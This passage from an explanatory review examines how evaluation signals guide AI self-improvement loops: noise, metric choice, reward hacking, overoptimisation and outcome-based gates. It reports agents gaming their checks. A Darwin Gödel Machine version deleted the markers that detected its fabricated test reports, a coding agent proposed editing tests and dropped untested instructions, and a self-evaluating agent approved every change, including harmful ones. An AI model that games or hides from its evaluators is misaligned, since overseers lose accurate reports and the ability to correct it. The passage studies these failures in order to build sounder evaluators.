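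The late copies come from the end of a single training run, so they should all be about equally good. The researchers then trained small models on 25 different collections of text and checked whether a benchmark ranked them in the same order as larger models trained on the same collections. The ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often the two rankings agreed. Neither half of the ratio predicted agreement well alone. HellaSwag scores, for example, are steady but too close together across models, while ARC-Challenge spreads the models out but moved by 1.7 points between late copies of the same model.

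A correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 63% of the variation, so the ratio is a good screening test but not a guarantee. The equivalent for an agent loop is to evaluate one unchanged version several times and compare the spread of its scores with the gaps between different versions. Heineman and colleagues also improved poor ratios by replacing right-or-wrong marks with a finer measure based on the probabilities the model assigned, and by dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. Some of the resulting subsets had fewer than half the questions and worked better than the full benchmark.

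Yes-or-no tasks need particular care. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same ratio to choose benchmarks for its language model, and removed yes-or-no ones such as BoolQ because models tended to swing between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the rarer one. The paper reviewer in *Hyperagents*, which also answers yes or no, similarly swung between harshness and leniency.

The speed of testing limits how many changes the loop can try. Listen Labs needs about two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory to test one version of its client assistant on hundreds of cases. That allows 12 versions a day, compared with 12 an hour for autoresearch. The company says it never found a good fix for this.

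The computing needed for evaluation also varies a lot between tasks. Based on estimates from Zhang and colleagues, an evaluation takes about 15,000 tokens for a coding task, 5,000 for a paper, 1,100 for a proof and 1,000 for a robot reward function, though the last figure leaves out the computing needed to train the robot with it. When the evaluator is an AI judge, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends accounting for the judge's computing separately from the agent's, because a judge that reads more or deliberates longer can change the scores while the agent stays the same.

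### What the agent can reach, and what the evaluator can see

An agent can influence its evaluation by editing the evaluator or by changing the evaluator's input. Listen Labs reports that its coding agent may suggest changing the tests unless the instructions forbid it. Hyperagents prevents such edits by denying the agent access to the evaluator. That would not have protected the time predictions in the emotion detector, because the coding agent didn't need to change the test. Reward hacking means raising the signal by exploiting its errors instead of serving the goal. One precaution is to spend an afternoon trying to raise the score by hand without doing the work. If a person can do it, the loop probably will too.

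The remaining test is whether the output itself contains the evidence of success. A video clip shows how long it is, but a sales email doesn't show whether it led to a sale. In a small pilot, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, found that a strong AI judge was good enough when the output contained the evidence and unreliable when it didn't.

Scientific papers are a mixed case because the experiments they describe may not support what they say. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a test called ResearchArena, in which coding agents carried out research and wrote papers about it. When automated reviewers read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also examined the code and data showed that these scores were too generous.

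### How the kinds of signal compare

The table shows how six common kinds of signal do on these tests. Its entries are rough judgements, and a particular signal may do better or worse than others of its kind.

| Signal | Ranks known cases correctly? | Separates similar versions? | Noise, time and cost | Agent's influence | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective result, such as a test suite or query time | Yes, for what it covers | Not if every version passes or fails | Usually steady, fast and cheap | Can sacrifice anything unmeasured | In the output when it runs, or in the world |
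| Simulator | As far as it matches reality | Often, because scores are continuous | Some noise; computing can be costly | Can exploit errors in the simulation | In a model of the world |
| Recorded human decision | As well as the people who decided | Poorly if the answer is yes or no | Cheap once the records exist | Can learn the deciders' habits | In past judgements |
| Live human reaction | Depends on what people notice | Only with many people | Noisy, slow and expensive | Can flatter or mislead | In people's responses |
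| AI judge | Varies, so needs an anchor | Better in pairs than on a scale | Fairly fast; sensitive to order and wording | Can write to please the judge | Usually in the output alone |
| Self-agreement | Poorly, since confident errors score well | Not once answers become uniform | Very cheap | Produces the signal itself | In the output alone |

Self-agreement is the share of repeated attempts on which a model gives the same answer. It can help spot uncertain answers, but it is a dangerous target because a model that reviews papers can score perfectly by accepting every one, even if its decisions are wrong.

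Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and ranked the signals similarly. They put formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests and other results from running code, then AI judges and other learned scorers, and finally a model's own confidence. Loops with signals nearer the top have shown stronger improvement, though Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Coding loops might also do well partly because language models have trained on enormous amounts of code, so the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of the signal.

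They go further and claim that the quality of a loop's evaluator sets the exact limit on how far the loop can improve. As an upper limit, this is nearly true by definition, because if the evaluator can't detect that one version is better than another, the gate can keep the better one only by chance.

A self-improvement loop can stop well short of the ceiling set by its evaluator. In Hyperagents, the same evaluator scored the paper-reviewing agents in every run, yet the runs with a fixed meta agent barely improved. An evaluator's quality also doesn't reduce to one number, because its errors can be random or systematic. Repeated measurement averages out random errors but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

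The ranking also doesn't cover whether the loop is addressing the right question. Chen and colleagues warn that a loop can have an honest, accurate evaluator and still optimise "the well-posed wrong question". A customer-service agent might get steadily better at explaining a confusing bill when customers need a clearer bill. A better evaluator of explanations would not reveal this, so someone has to revisit the written goal from time to time.

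### Two reviewers and three ways to score them

Even after the kind of signal is chosen, the formula that turns it into a number can determine which version scores highest. The notes file from the Hyperagents run contains an example. Version 55 of the paper reviewer had an accuracy of 63%. It accepted 38% of the papers that the conference had accepted and rejected 88% of the others. Version 64 had an accuracy of 61%, accepting 64% of the papers that the conference had accepted and rejecting 58% of the others. These figures are consistent only if the conference had accepted half the papers in the set, so the results per 100 papers were as follows.

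| | Version 55 | Version 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers it accepted | 19 | 32 |
| Accepted papers it rejected | 31 | 18 |
| Rejected papers it accepted | 6 | 21 |
| Rejected papers it rejected | 44 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 63% | 61% |
| F1 score | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Cost if missing an accepted paper counts double | 68 | 57 |

Accuracy prefers version 55. The F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that were right with the share of accepted papers it found, prefers version 64. It is calculated as

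F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + wrong acceptances + missed papers)

and it ignores correct rejections, which are version 55's strength. The last row adds up the mistakes, with two points for each missed paper and one for each wrong acceptance. Version 64 wins on this measure whenever a missed paper is more than about 1.15 times as bad as a wrong acceptance.

That judgement depends on the publication venue, so data on the two reviewers cannot settle it. The organisers of a workshop with plenty of room might be most reluctant to reject good work, while the editors of a journal that has just retracted three papers would probably worry more about accepting bad work.

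The scores also depend on the share of papers that are accepted. Suppose the two reviewers had the same error rates on accepted and rejected papers, but at a conference that accepts only a quarter of its submissions. Version 55's accuracy would rise to about 76% and version 64's would fall to about 60%. With a missed paper still counting double, version 55 would now have the lower weighted error, at 40 per 100 papers against 49.5. But a useless reviewer that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 75%, nearly the same as version 55.

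The two-point difference in accuracy is also well within noise. Version 64 accepted 28 more papers than version 55, so they must have disagreed on at least 28 of the 100. If they disagreed on exactly 28, version 55 was right on 15 and version 64 on 13, a split one might expect from tossing a coin. The difference in leniency is much harder to attribute to chance, since version 64 found 13 more of the 50 accepted papers.

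A gate that kept only the higher scorer would therefore have deleted version 64 essentially by chance. In the Hyperagents lottery, a gap this size near the top of the archive changes an agent's weight by only about 5%. In its notes, the meta agent called version 64 the best balance and proposed combining that balance with version 55's critical reasoning, a distinction it could not have drawn from accuracy alone.

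Proof grading involves a similar choice. If a proof is worth 6 points, accuracy counts a grade of 7 as just as wrong as a grade of 0. Much of the improved grader's gain came from one-point corrections. It gave full marks to 28 fewer almost-correct proofs and zero to 31 fewer partial ones. This helps explain why accuracy rose by four percentage points while the average distance from the human grade barely changed.

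All these formulas reward agreement with the committee's decisions rather than the quality of the reviews. An agent can raise its agreement just by learning how often committees reject papers, and the meta agent's target for rejections was a step in that direction. To measure useful reviewing, researchers could plant errors in sound papers and count how many the reviewer finds and explains. This test would miss other parts of a reviewer's job, such as judging whether a result is interesting, but an agent couldn't score well just by matching the rejection rate.

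### Combining several scores

Most goals have several parts, and combining them into one number fixes how much each part counts. The joint Hyperagents runs averaged the paper-review and robot scores, so one more correct paper review in 100 counted as much as a gain of 0.01 on the robot task. A change that got ten more reviews in 100 wrong but raised the robot score by 0.12 would count as progress, even if nobody wanted that trade-off.

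An average also favours whichever part is easiest to improve. A formatting fix alone takes the paper reviewer from invalid answers to coin-flip accuracy, which adds 0.25 to the average. An agent would have to raise the robot task's score by 0.5 to add the same amount. Early in a run, fixing output formats first is therefore a good way to raise the average.

The rule that stops both evaluations when an agent fails a small sample of either task changes these incentives again. Suppose an agent's reward functions would score 0.8, but it can't produce a valid paper review. A plain average would give it 0.4. Under the rule, it writes only three of its six reward functions and the rest count as zero, so its robot score drops to 0.4 and its average to 0.2. An agent that scores 0.5 on paper review by guessing and 0.1 on the robot task averages 0.3 and ranks higher. The rule therefore makes the search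 favour mediocre generalists over strong specialists, which may be what a laboratory wants from a general-purpose improver but is a poor way to find the best designer of reward functions.

A combined score also hides why an agent failed. A wrong answer and a missing one can both score zero, but they need different fixes. In *Predict Before You Modify*, a follow-up to Hyperagents, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) kept the equal weighting but made their system forecast results task by task.

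An agent can damage anything the combined score doesn't measure without lowering that score. Listen Labs' client assistant can draw many types of chart, each with its own instructions in the prompt. When the tests didn't cover a chart type, the coding agent tended to cut the instructions for that type to shorten the prompt, and the feature got worse. The company suggests either adding a test for every feature, which makes each round slower and more expensive, or telling the agent explicitly which features to keep. It says the second option works reasonably well, provided somebody also reads the proposed changes closely. Its engineers sometimes reject the fastest version of a database query because the code has become too hard to maintain.

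A useful measure can be tracked without being included in the average. *Olmo 3* left CruxEval, a test of whether a model can predict what code will do, out of its main average because it was too noisy, but still tracked it separately as a relevant and distinctive measure.

If some aspect of performance must not get worse, setting a minimum for it is usually safer than giving it a weight in a combined score, where enough improvement elsewhere can offset the loss. Listen Labs' gate could have rejected any version of the emotion detector whose time predictions fell below a set standard, and used the emotion score only to choose among the rest. This would have required people to label the times in at least some of the videos.

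## What optimisation does to an imperfect signal

A minimum standard protects only what somebody measures, and every measurement has some error. Occasional errors do little harm when people use a score only to report results, but a self-improvement loop uses it to select the highest-scoring versions. Some of those versions are good, others score highly because of errors in their favour, and trying more versions produces more of both kinds.

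### Goal value, signal value and the gap

A notation from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, helps to keep the two apart. Let x be a task and y the agent's output. R(x, y) is what the output is really worth, and R̂(x, y) is the score the evaluator gives it. For an agent π, averaging over the tasks and over the outputs it might produce gives

J(π) = average of R(x, y), the expected goal value

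Ĵ(π) = average of R̂(x, y), the expected signal value

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), the gap

Researchers cannot observe J directly, so they estimate it with a measure that is slower but better than the signal, such as expert review. The gap is also meaningful only if R and R̂ use the same scale.

A large gap can be harmless if it is the same for every agent. An evaluator that adds 0.2 to every score, for example, still ranks all the agents correctly. A gap that differs between agents is a problem because the loop can then raise Ĵ by moving towards agents with a larger gap.

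The loop uses only an average score over a limited number of tasks, which differs from Ĵ by chance. A version can look better than it is because it happened to get tasks that suited it, or because the evaluator consistently overrates what it does. It can also interfere with the measurement, so that the score no longer describes its behaviour. Each of these three problems needs a different remedy.

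### Luck

Suppose a loop produces 100 versions of a paper reviewer, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on its own 100 papers. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 72%. The loop would report a gain of 12 points even though accuracy had not improved. With 1,000 papers per version, the top score would be about 64%.

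In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to choosing among a language model's outputs.

Scoring every version on the same 100 papers reduces the effect. An easy set of papers raises all the scores together, so it doesn't help any one version win. Only luck that the versions don't share can do that, and related versions of an agent have less of it because they tend to get the same papers right. If their results on each paper have a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 100 versions will score about 66% instead of 72%.

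A fresh test removes the inflation. On 100 papers that played no part in the choice, the winner's expected score is 60%, because its luck on the old papers doesn't carry over. The result could still easily be 55% or 65%. If the loop runs many candidates through the final test and keeps the best, the winning score is inflated again.

In a real loop some versions are better than others, and the winner is usually a mixture of quality and luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the mixture. When quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, and the noise averages zero,

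expected quality = mean + (score − mean) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the reviewers' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, the fraction would be 9 / (9 + 24), or about 0.27. A version that scored 12 points above the mean would then be, on average, 3.3 points better than the mean. Under these assumptions, a higher score still always implies higher expected quality. Noise of this kind wastes much of the loop's effort, but it doesn't make more selection worse than less, as systematic error can.

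### Systematic error

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. In a hypothetical model with three types of output, the third type, the exploit, is worthless but gets the highest score from the evaluator.

| Type of output | Probability | Goal value | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
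| Good | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0 | 1.2 |

The system returns an exploit whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it returns a good output if there is one.

| Samples | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected signal | Expected goal value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.13 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

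Selection raises the goal value up to a peak at 16 or 17 samples, by which point the samples very probably include a good output. After that, more samples mostly add chances to find an exploit, and the goal value falls while the signal keeps rising. From 61 samples on, the system does worse than if it had returned a single output without looking at the score.

This evaluator would have looked reliable in an ordinary check, because it scores 99% of the model's outputs exactly right and its scores have a correlation of 0.73 with their true value. It fails because its rare error puts a worthless output above the best honest ones. If it gave exploits 0.9 instead of 1.2, it would still overrate them badly, but a good output would outscore them whenever both appeared, and the top-scoring output of 100 samples would almost always be a good one. A check on known cases should therefore include extreme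 scores as well as typical ones.

New tasks don't remove this kind of error, and detecting it takes a different evaluator. The exploit scores well on new tasks for the same reason it did on the old ones, so a new test with the same evaluator would confirm the false gain.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully in language models. They worked with reward models, which are language models trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which output people will prefer. Collecting enough human choices to trace the whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,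 as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the true score of its outputs.

To measure how far the optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, where a policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its possible outputs. The divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the outputs of the new policy, and it is zero if nothing has changed. With d as its square root, the true score followed

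best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α describes the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α / 2β with a height of α² / 4β, so halving β doubles the gain available. Larger proxies had a lower β. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size was hardly better than chance.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The study's weakness is that it used another reward model as the "truth". This left out any difference between the choices people make when labelling and what they actually want, so optimising against human labels could go wrong in further ways.

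Later work has found the same curve in other settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows. Its remedy, which kept accuracy improving, is a form of pessimism, the reinforcement-learning principle of discounting uncertain rewards.

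Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, under some technical conditions, the goal value has at most one turning point. It may therefore rise and then fall, as in the hump, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Optimising a signal that overrates the most common outputs could lower the goal value from the first step.

How far optimisation can usefully go also depends on how much the evaluator has learned. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

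√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the evaluator and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to follow. The team tested the part about M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, evaluators trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The formula explained roughly 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. A plain log M did almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the diminishing returns. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter.

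These results concern models that answer single prompts, and nobody has measured the same curves for loops that rewrite agents. A better evaluator should still allow more optimisation in those loops, but the formulas may not hold.

### When a signal is safe to optimise

In the same year as the first curves, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, published the first formal definition. A signal and a goal are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

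J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

Raising the signal can lower the goal value only if some policy scores higher than another on the signal but lower on the goal.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A signal that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A signal that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because it may give a better and a worse plan the same score but never scores the worse one higher.

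That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores higher on the signal than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but the owner would score it lower (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a signal is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does, or if the signal or the goal has the same value for every policy.

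This is less of a problem for self-improvement than it sounds, because a loop compares a limited number of versions, and for any finite set of policies some imperfect signals never rank a pair in the wrong order. But a given signal may not be one of them, and each new version adds comparisons that could go wrong. The definition also doesn't account for how likely a misranked pair is to come up in the loop or how much harm it would cause.

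In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a definition closer to practice. A signal is hackable if it correlates with the goal under the starting policy, but fully optimising it leaves the goal value lower than at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the 2022 definition. The signal in the best-of-n example is hackable by the 2024 definition, since its correlation starts at 0.73 and full optimisation would return only exploits. A hackable signal can still be worth using, as a system that stopped at 20 samples would have gained from this one.

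### Why distance doesn't predict harm

If damage comes from optimising too far, an obvious precaution is to limit how far the policy can move. Best-of-n has a limit built in. The divergence from the starting policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 2.05 for 20 samples and 3.62 for 100. Gao and colleagues treated this as the exact value, but Wahi cites a later proof that it is an upper bound. In the three-output example, where many samples tie, the true values are 1.74 and 3.11.

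A limit on distance does limit how much the gap can grow. If the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M (here not a number of comparisons), then moving a distance D in KL divergence changes the gap by at most M√(D/2). In the example, M is 1.2. For 20 samples, the formula limits the gap's growth to 1.12, while the actual growth is 0.21. The gap could never grow by more than 1.19 in any case, so the guarantee adds little.

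A more fundamental problem is that distance doesn't measure whether probability has moved towards outputs the evaluator overrates. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the evaluator scores at 1. The gap starts at 0.33. Shifting probability towards one of the other outputs, to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) with the overrated output in the middle, covers a distance of 0.280 but reduces the gap to 0.15. A shift towards the overrated output, to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27), covers only 0.013 but raises the gap to 0.40.

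Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain in the true score, and also for the same damage. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak true score. Divergence is therefore a useful measure of how much optimisation has taken place within one method, but the same divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimisation in two methods.

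### Weights, selection and prompts

A system can act on a signal by retraining the model's weights, by selecting among outputs, or by rewriting the text the model reads. Wahi compares how each of these can lead to an exploit.

| | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which output the system returns | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| Route to an exploit | Training can make a rare one common | The model has to produce it first | One instruction can cause it on many tasks |
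| Limit on divergence | A penalty during training, or stopping early | log n − (n − 1)/n | None that follows from the length of the text |
| What remains afterwards | The altered model | Nothing, unless the system stores the choice | The text, until someone removes it |
| What people can inspect | Behaviour, but hardly the parameters | The candidates and their scores | The text, though its effects may surprise them |

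Prompting is not always the mildest of these methods, as a calculation in the same paper shows. It models each method's effect on five possible outputs, starting from a goal value of 0.31. When the evaluator overrated rare, poor outputs, selection raised the goal value to 0.68 and then drove it down towards 0.10. The stand-in for training peaked at 0.67 and fell to 0.40, while the stand-in for prompting, which was more constrained, ended at 0.60. When the evaluator overrated a *common* poor output, all three lowered the goal value, and prompting took it down to 0.04. The calculation is exact but uses invented numbers, so it shows that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

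Most self-improvement loops combine rewriting with selection. The best-of-n bound doesn't cover these loops, because it assumes n independent samples from a fixed starting policy, and each round of a loop starts from a policy that earlier rounds have changed.

Combining methods can also turn a small fault into a large one that testing each method separately would miss. Suppose that a prompt change in the three-output example raises the share of exploits from 1% to 3% and lowers the share of ordinary outputs by the same amount. For single outputs, the signal rises slightly from 0.56 to 0.57, so a gate would accept the change, and the goal value barely falls. But if the system then picks the highest-scoring of 20 outputs, the prompt change lowers the goal value from 0.77 to 0.51, which is worse than not selecting.

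### Selection alone can be enough

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, August 2026) tested, on a real research problem, whether the damage occurs only when a system adapts to its evaluator round after round, or also when the best of several independent attempts is picked. A language model wrote programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns to which certain proteins bind. The signal was a score on 15 synthetic data sets. The full benchmark used data for 53 real proteins, and the search had no access to the results.

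Besides running loops, Smith collected two pools of programs, one for each of two prompts, about 200 programs in total. The model wrote each program in a single attempt. For most of them, a higher signal went with a higher score on the full benchmark. But in one pool, the program with the highest signal did very badly on the full benchmark. Picking the best of N programs from that pool by signal gave worse results as N grew, because a larger sample was more likely to include that program. In the other pool, results improved as N grew and then levelled off.

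This closely resembles the best-of-n example, even in its numbers, since one program in a pool of 114 is a little under 1%. The decline therefore depends largely on a single program. The study shows that selection without iteration can break the link between a proxy and the full benchmark, but one pool out of two is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Iteration could do the same damage. In one run, the signal climbed to 1.02 while the score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. In three systems based on evolutionary search, programs from the middle of the runs did well, but programs with nearly perfect signals at the end scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the full benchmark or found no motifs.

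Smith tried ten versions of the loop, most of them with parts of a scientific method, such as written hypotheses and predictions. Seven of the ten did not score higher on the signal than the best of 15 independent attempts from one of the two pools. The version that clearly did best had a minimal prompt, with little more than the problem and the last attempt. Its runs reached an average signal of 0.891, compared with an expected 0.846 for the best of 15 attempts.

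That lead disappeared on the full benchmark, where the best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874 and the best single attempt scored 0.876. That single attempt had a signal of only 0.802, so a loop that kept the highest signal would not have selected it. The comparison is also subject to a winner's curse, because Smith identified the best programs by their scores on the full benchmark. The highest score in the whole study, 0.882, came from a set-up whose two repeat runs reached 0.805 and 0.702.

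This evidence comes from one independent researcher, one problem and one model. It also doesn't separate luck from systematic error, since a program can fail on the 53 proteins because it happened to fit the 15 data sets or because synthetic data consistently differ from real DNA. Even so, anyone who claims that a loop has learned something should compare it with the same number of independent attempts, on data that the search didn't use.

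### Interfering with the measurement

In the cases so far, the evaluator examined what the agent had produced and misjudged it. An agent can also change what the evaluator examines. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did this by deleting the markers used to detect false tool reports, which raised Ĵ to its maximum without improving J, the honesty of the reports.

Sakana AI explains that the invented test logs became part of the agent's own context, so in later steps it treated its code as tested when it wasn't. A version that hides this fault from the check leaves the problem in place and removes the warning. The researchers discovered the concealment because the archive records every change and the version it came from, so they could trace the perfect score to the deleted markers.

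This does not require an intention to deceive, since deleting a marker may be an easier edit to find than one that stops the invented reports. The check could have been quite accurate for all the earlier versions, which left the markers in place. More test cases or a more careful reading of the same output would not have helped, because deleting the markers had removed the evidence.

Interference is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that put itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that the reward model judged the attempt a success. One could describe this as an error by the evaluator or as interference with its view. Their definition of reward hacking covers both, and they treat tampering with the reward as a special case.

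The distinction still helps in choosing a repair. An evaluator that misjudges the evidence it receives needs better judgement, while one that the agent can hide evidence from needs a source that the agent can't write to, such as a record of tool calls kept by the surrounding software.

Gao and colleagues expected the difference to grow as models became more capable. They thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. A smooth curve gives some notice because the goal value levels off before it falls, but interference may give none, since a single edit can take the signal from poor to perfect.

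## Signals from simulators and measured outcomes

Of the evidence an agent can't alter, the best is usually a measured result in the world. An agent can claim that a new web page will attract customers or that a recipe will yield more protein, but its claims don't change what a sales database or a laboratory instrument records. These measurements can be slow, expensive and noisy, and even when they are accurate, they can be of the wrong thing.

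### Evaluators inside and outside the transcript

Some evaluators judge an agent only from its transcript, the record of what it wrote, did and produced. That is enough to check whether a report has five sections. Other evaluators gather evidence from outside the transcript, for example by querying a database or reading a site's web analytics.

Park and Choi became interested in the difference because of a loop that ran a consumer web service for six weeks. The loop evaluated its own rounds and counted a new analysis as progress. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. One anonymous case can't establish a cause, so they designed an experiment.

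The agent in the experiment edits the sign-up pages of a small web application and tries to increase the number of sign-ups. A formula simulates the users. It calculates a probability of signing up from four properties of the finished pages: whether there is a clear button inviting people to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. It then applies this probability to a fixed group of simulated visitors. The random numbers are the same in every round of a run, so the number of sign-ups changes only if the pages do.

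The evaluator runs on a separate network that the agent can't reach. They share only the folder of finished pages, which the evaluator can read but not alter. Before each run, the researchers placed a secret string on the evaluator's side and confirmed that the agent could not fetch it even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every round and never found it.

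They compared three gates:

- The self-verdict accepts a change if the agent edits the files and explains why the edit is an improvement.
- The AI judge is a stronger model than the agent. It reads the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions tell it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative edits that make the page heavier.
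- The outcome gate accepts a change only if the simulated sign-ups rise, and it tells the agent the new count.

Each gate had three runs of six rounds, for 54 rounds in total. If a gate rejected a change, the system restored the last accepted version. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, but 30 rounds (56%) brought none. For each gate, the table gives totals for the 18 rounds, calculated from the published rates, and average sign-ups over the three runs. The pages started at 33.3 sign-ups.

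| Gate | Changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Sign-ups at best | Sign-ups at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verdict | 18 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| AI judge | 9 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outcome | 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge's error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Of the nine changes it accepted, four (44%) reduced sign-ups. Of the eight changes that would have helped, it rejected three (37.5%, which the abstract rounds to 38%). It accepted helpful changes more often than harmful ones, but 18 decisions are too few to rule out chance.

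All three gates worked well at first because the starting pages had obvious faults. In one run with the self-verdict, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page and dropped a verification step. These changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three rounds. The agent then added praise from users, an email field and a named testimonial. These are all standard advice, but each lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

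### Did the judge lack skill or information?

The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the heavier page lost 23 sign-ups. It rejected two rewrites for possibly breaking some links, though they would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups.

To test whether this kind of judge was simply incompetent, Park and Choi gave it a task where success was visible in the output. The pages had to meet five requirements, such as exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text, and every evaluator received the list. The judge made no errors. The self-verdict still accepted everything, though half of it brought no gain. In an earlier set-up, the judge had made some errors on this task too, but these disappeared once it received the complete files and the exact changes.

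The control shows that the judge could apply a known standard, but it doesn't quite show that the evaluator has to be outside the transcript. The four properties that determined sign-ups were all in the files, and the judge could have calculated the page size or counted the words. It lacked information about how much each property mattered to these users. A judge given the measured effects of past changes might have learned this, but the one in the experiment was given only its own past verdicts. The experiment gives firmer support to the conclusion that the loop has to use measured outcomes at some point.

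*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a milder form of the same limit. An AI judge compared answers written with and without a user's feedback. It preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where the judge's own model could have fixed the answer without feedback. On questions where the model needed the feedback to fix the answer, it did so 72.2% of the time, still well above chance.

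The outcome gate in Park and Choi's experiment made better decisions than the others and also gave the agent numbers to learn from. To separate these effects, they added three runs in which the agent received only "accepted" or "rejected". Final sign-ups averaged 110.0 in these runs and 113.0 in the runs with numbers, so most of the gate's advantage seems to have come from its better decisions. However, individual runs ranged from 104 to 122 without the numbers and from 92 to 130 with them, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the numbers.

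That advantage is partly built in, because a gate that accepts a change only when the count rises can't accept a harmful one or let the count fall. Its zeros in the table therefore aren't findings. The experiment did measure how often the other two gates went wrong, but that depends on weights the researchers chose. If the formula had rewarded testimonials, the agent's later edits would have looked much better. Park and Choi reply that real users are also hard to predict, and cite reports that around two-thirds of the ideas experts find plausible fail to help in online experiments. Those reports support the direction of the result but not its size.

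The paper is a preliminary draft about a pilot with one agent, one judge and three runs per gate. The draft also redefines its main measure. The original definition counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. The bad changes that the first two gates accepted all did harm, so all three gates would have received a perfect score. The new definition is more sensible, and the paper discloses the switch, but a confirmatory study would have fixed the definition beforehand.

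The outcome being counted can also be the wrong one. When the agent removed the step that verified a user's email address, the formula gave seven more sign-ups. The judge had rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The table lists this as an error by the judge, though many companies would agree with the judge.

### Waiting for real users

Park and Choi's simulated users respond instantly and without noise. Suppose 10% of a real site's visitors sign up and a change would raise this to 11%. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test needs about 15,000 visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would need about a month to test one change, whereas autoresearch can run 100 experiments in a night.

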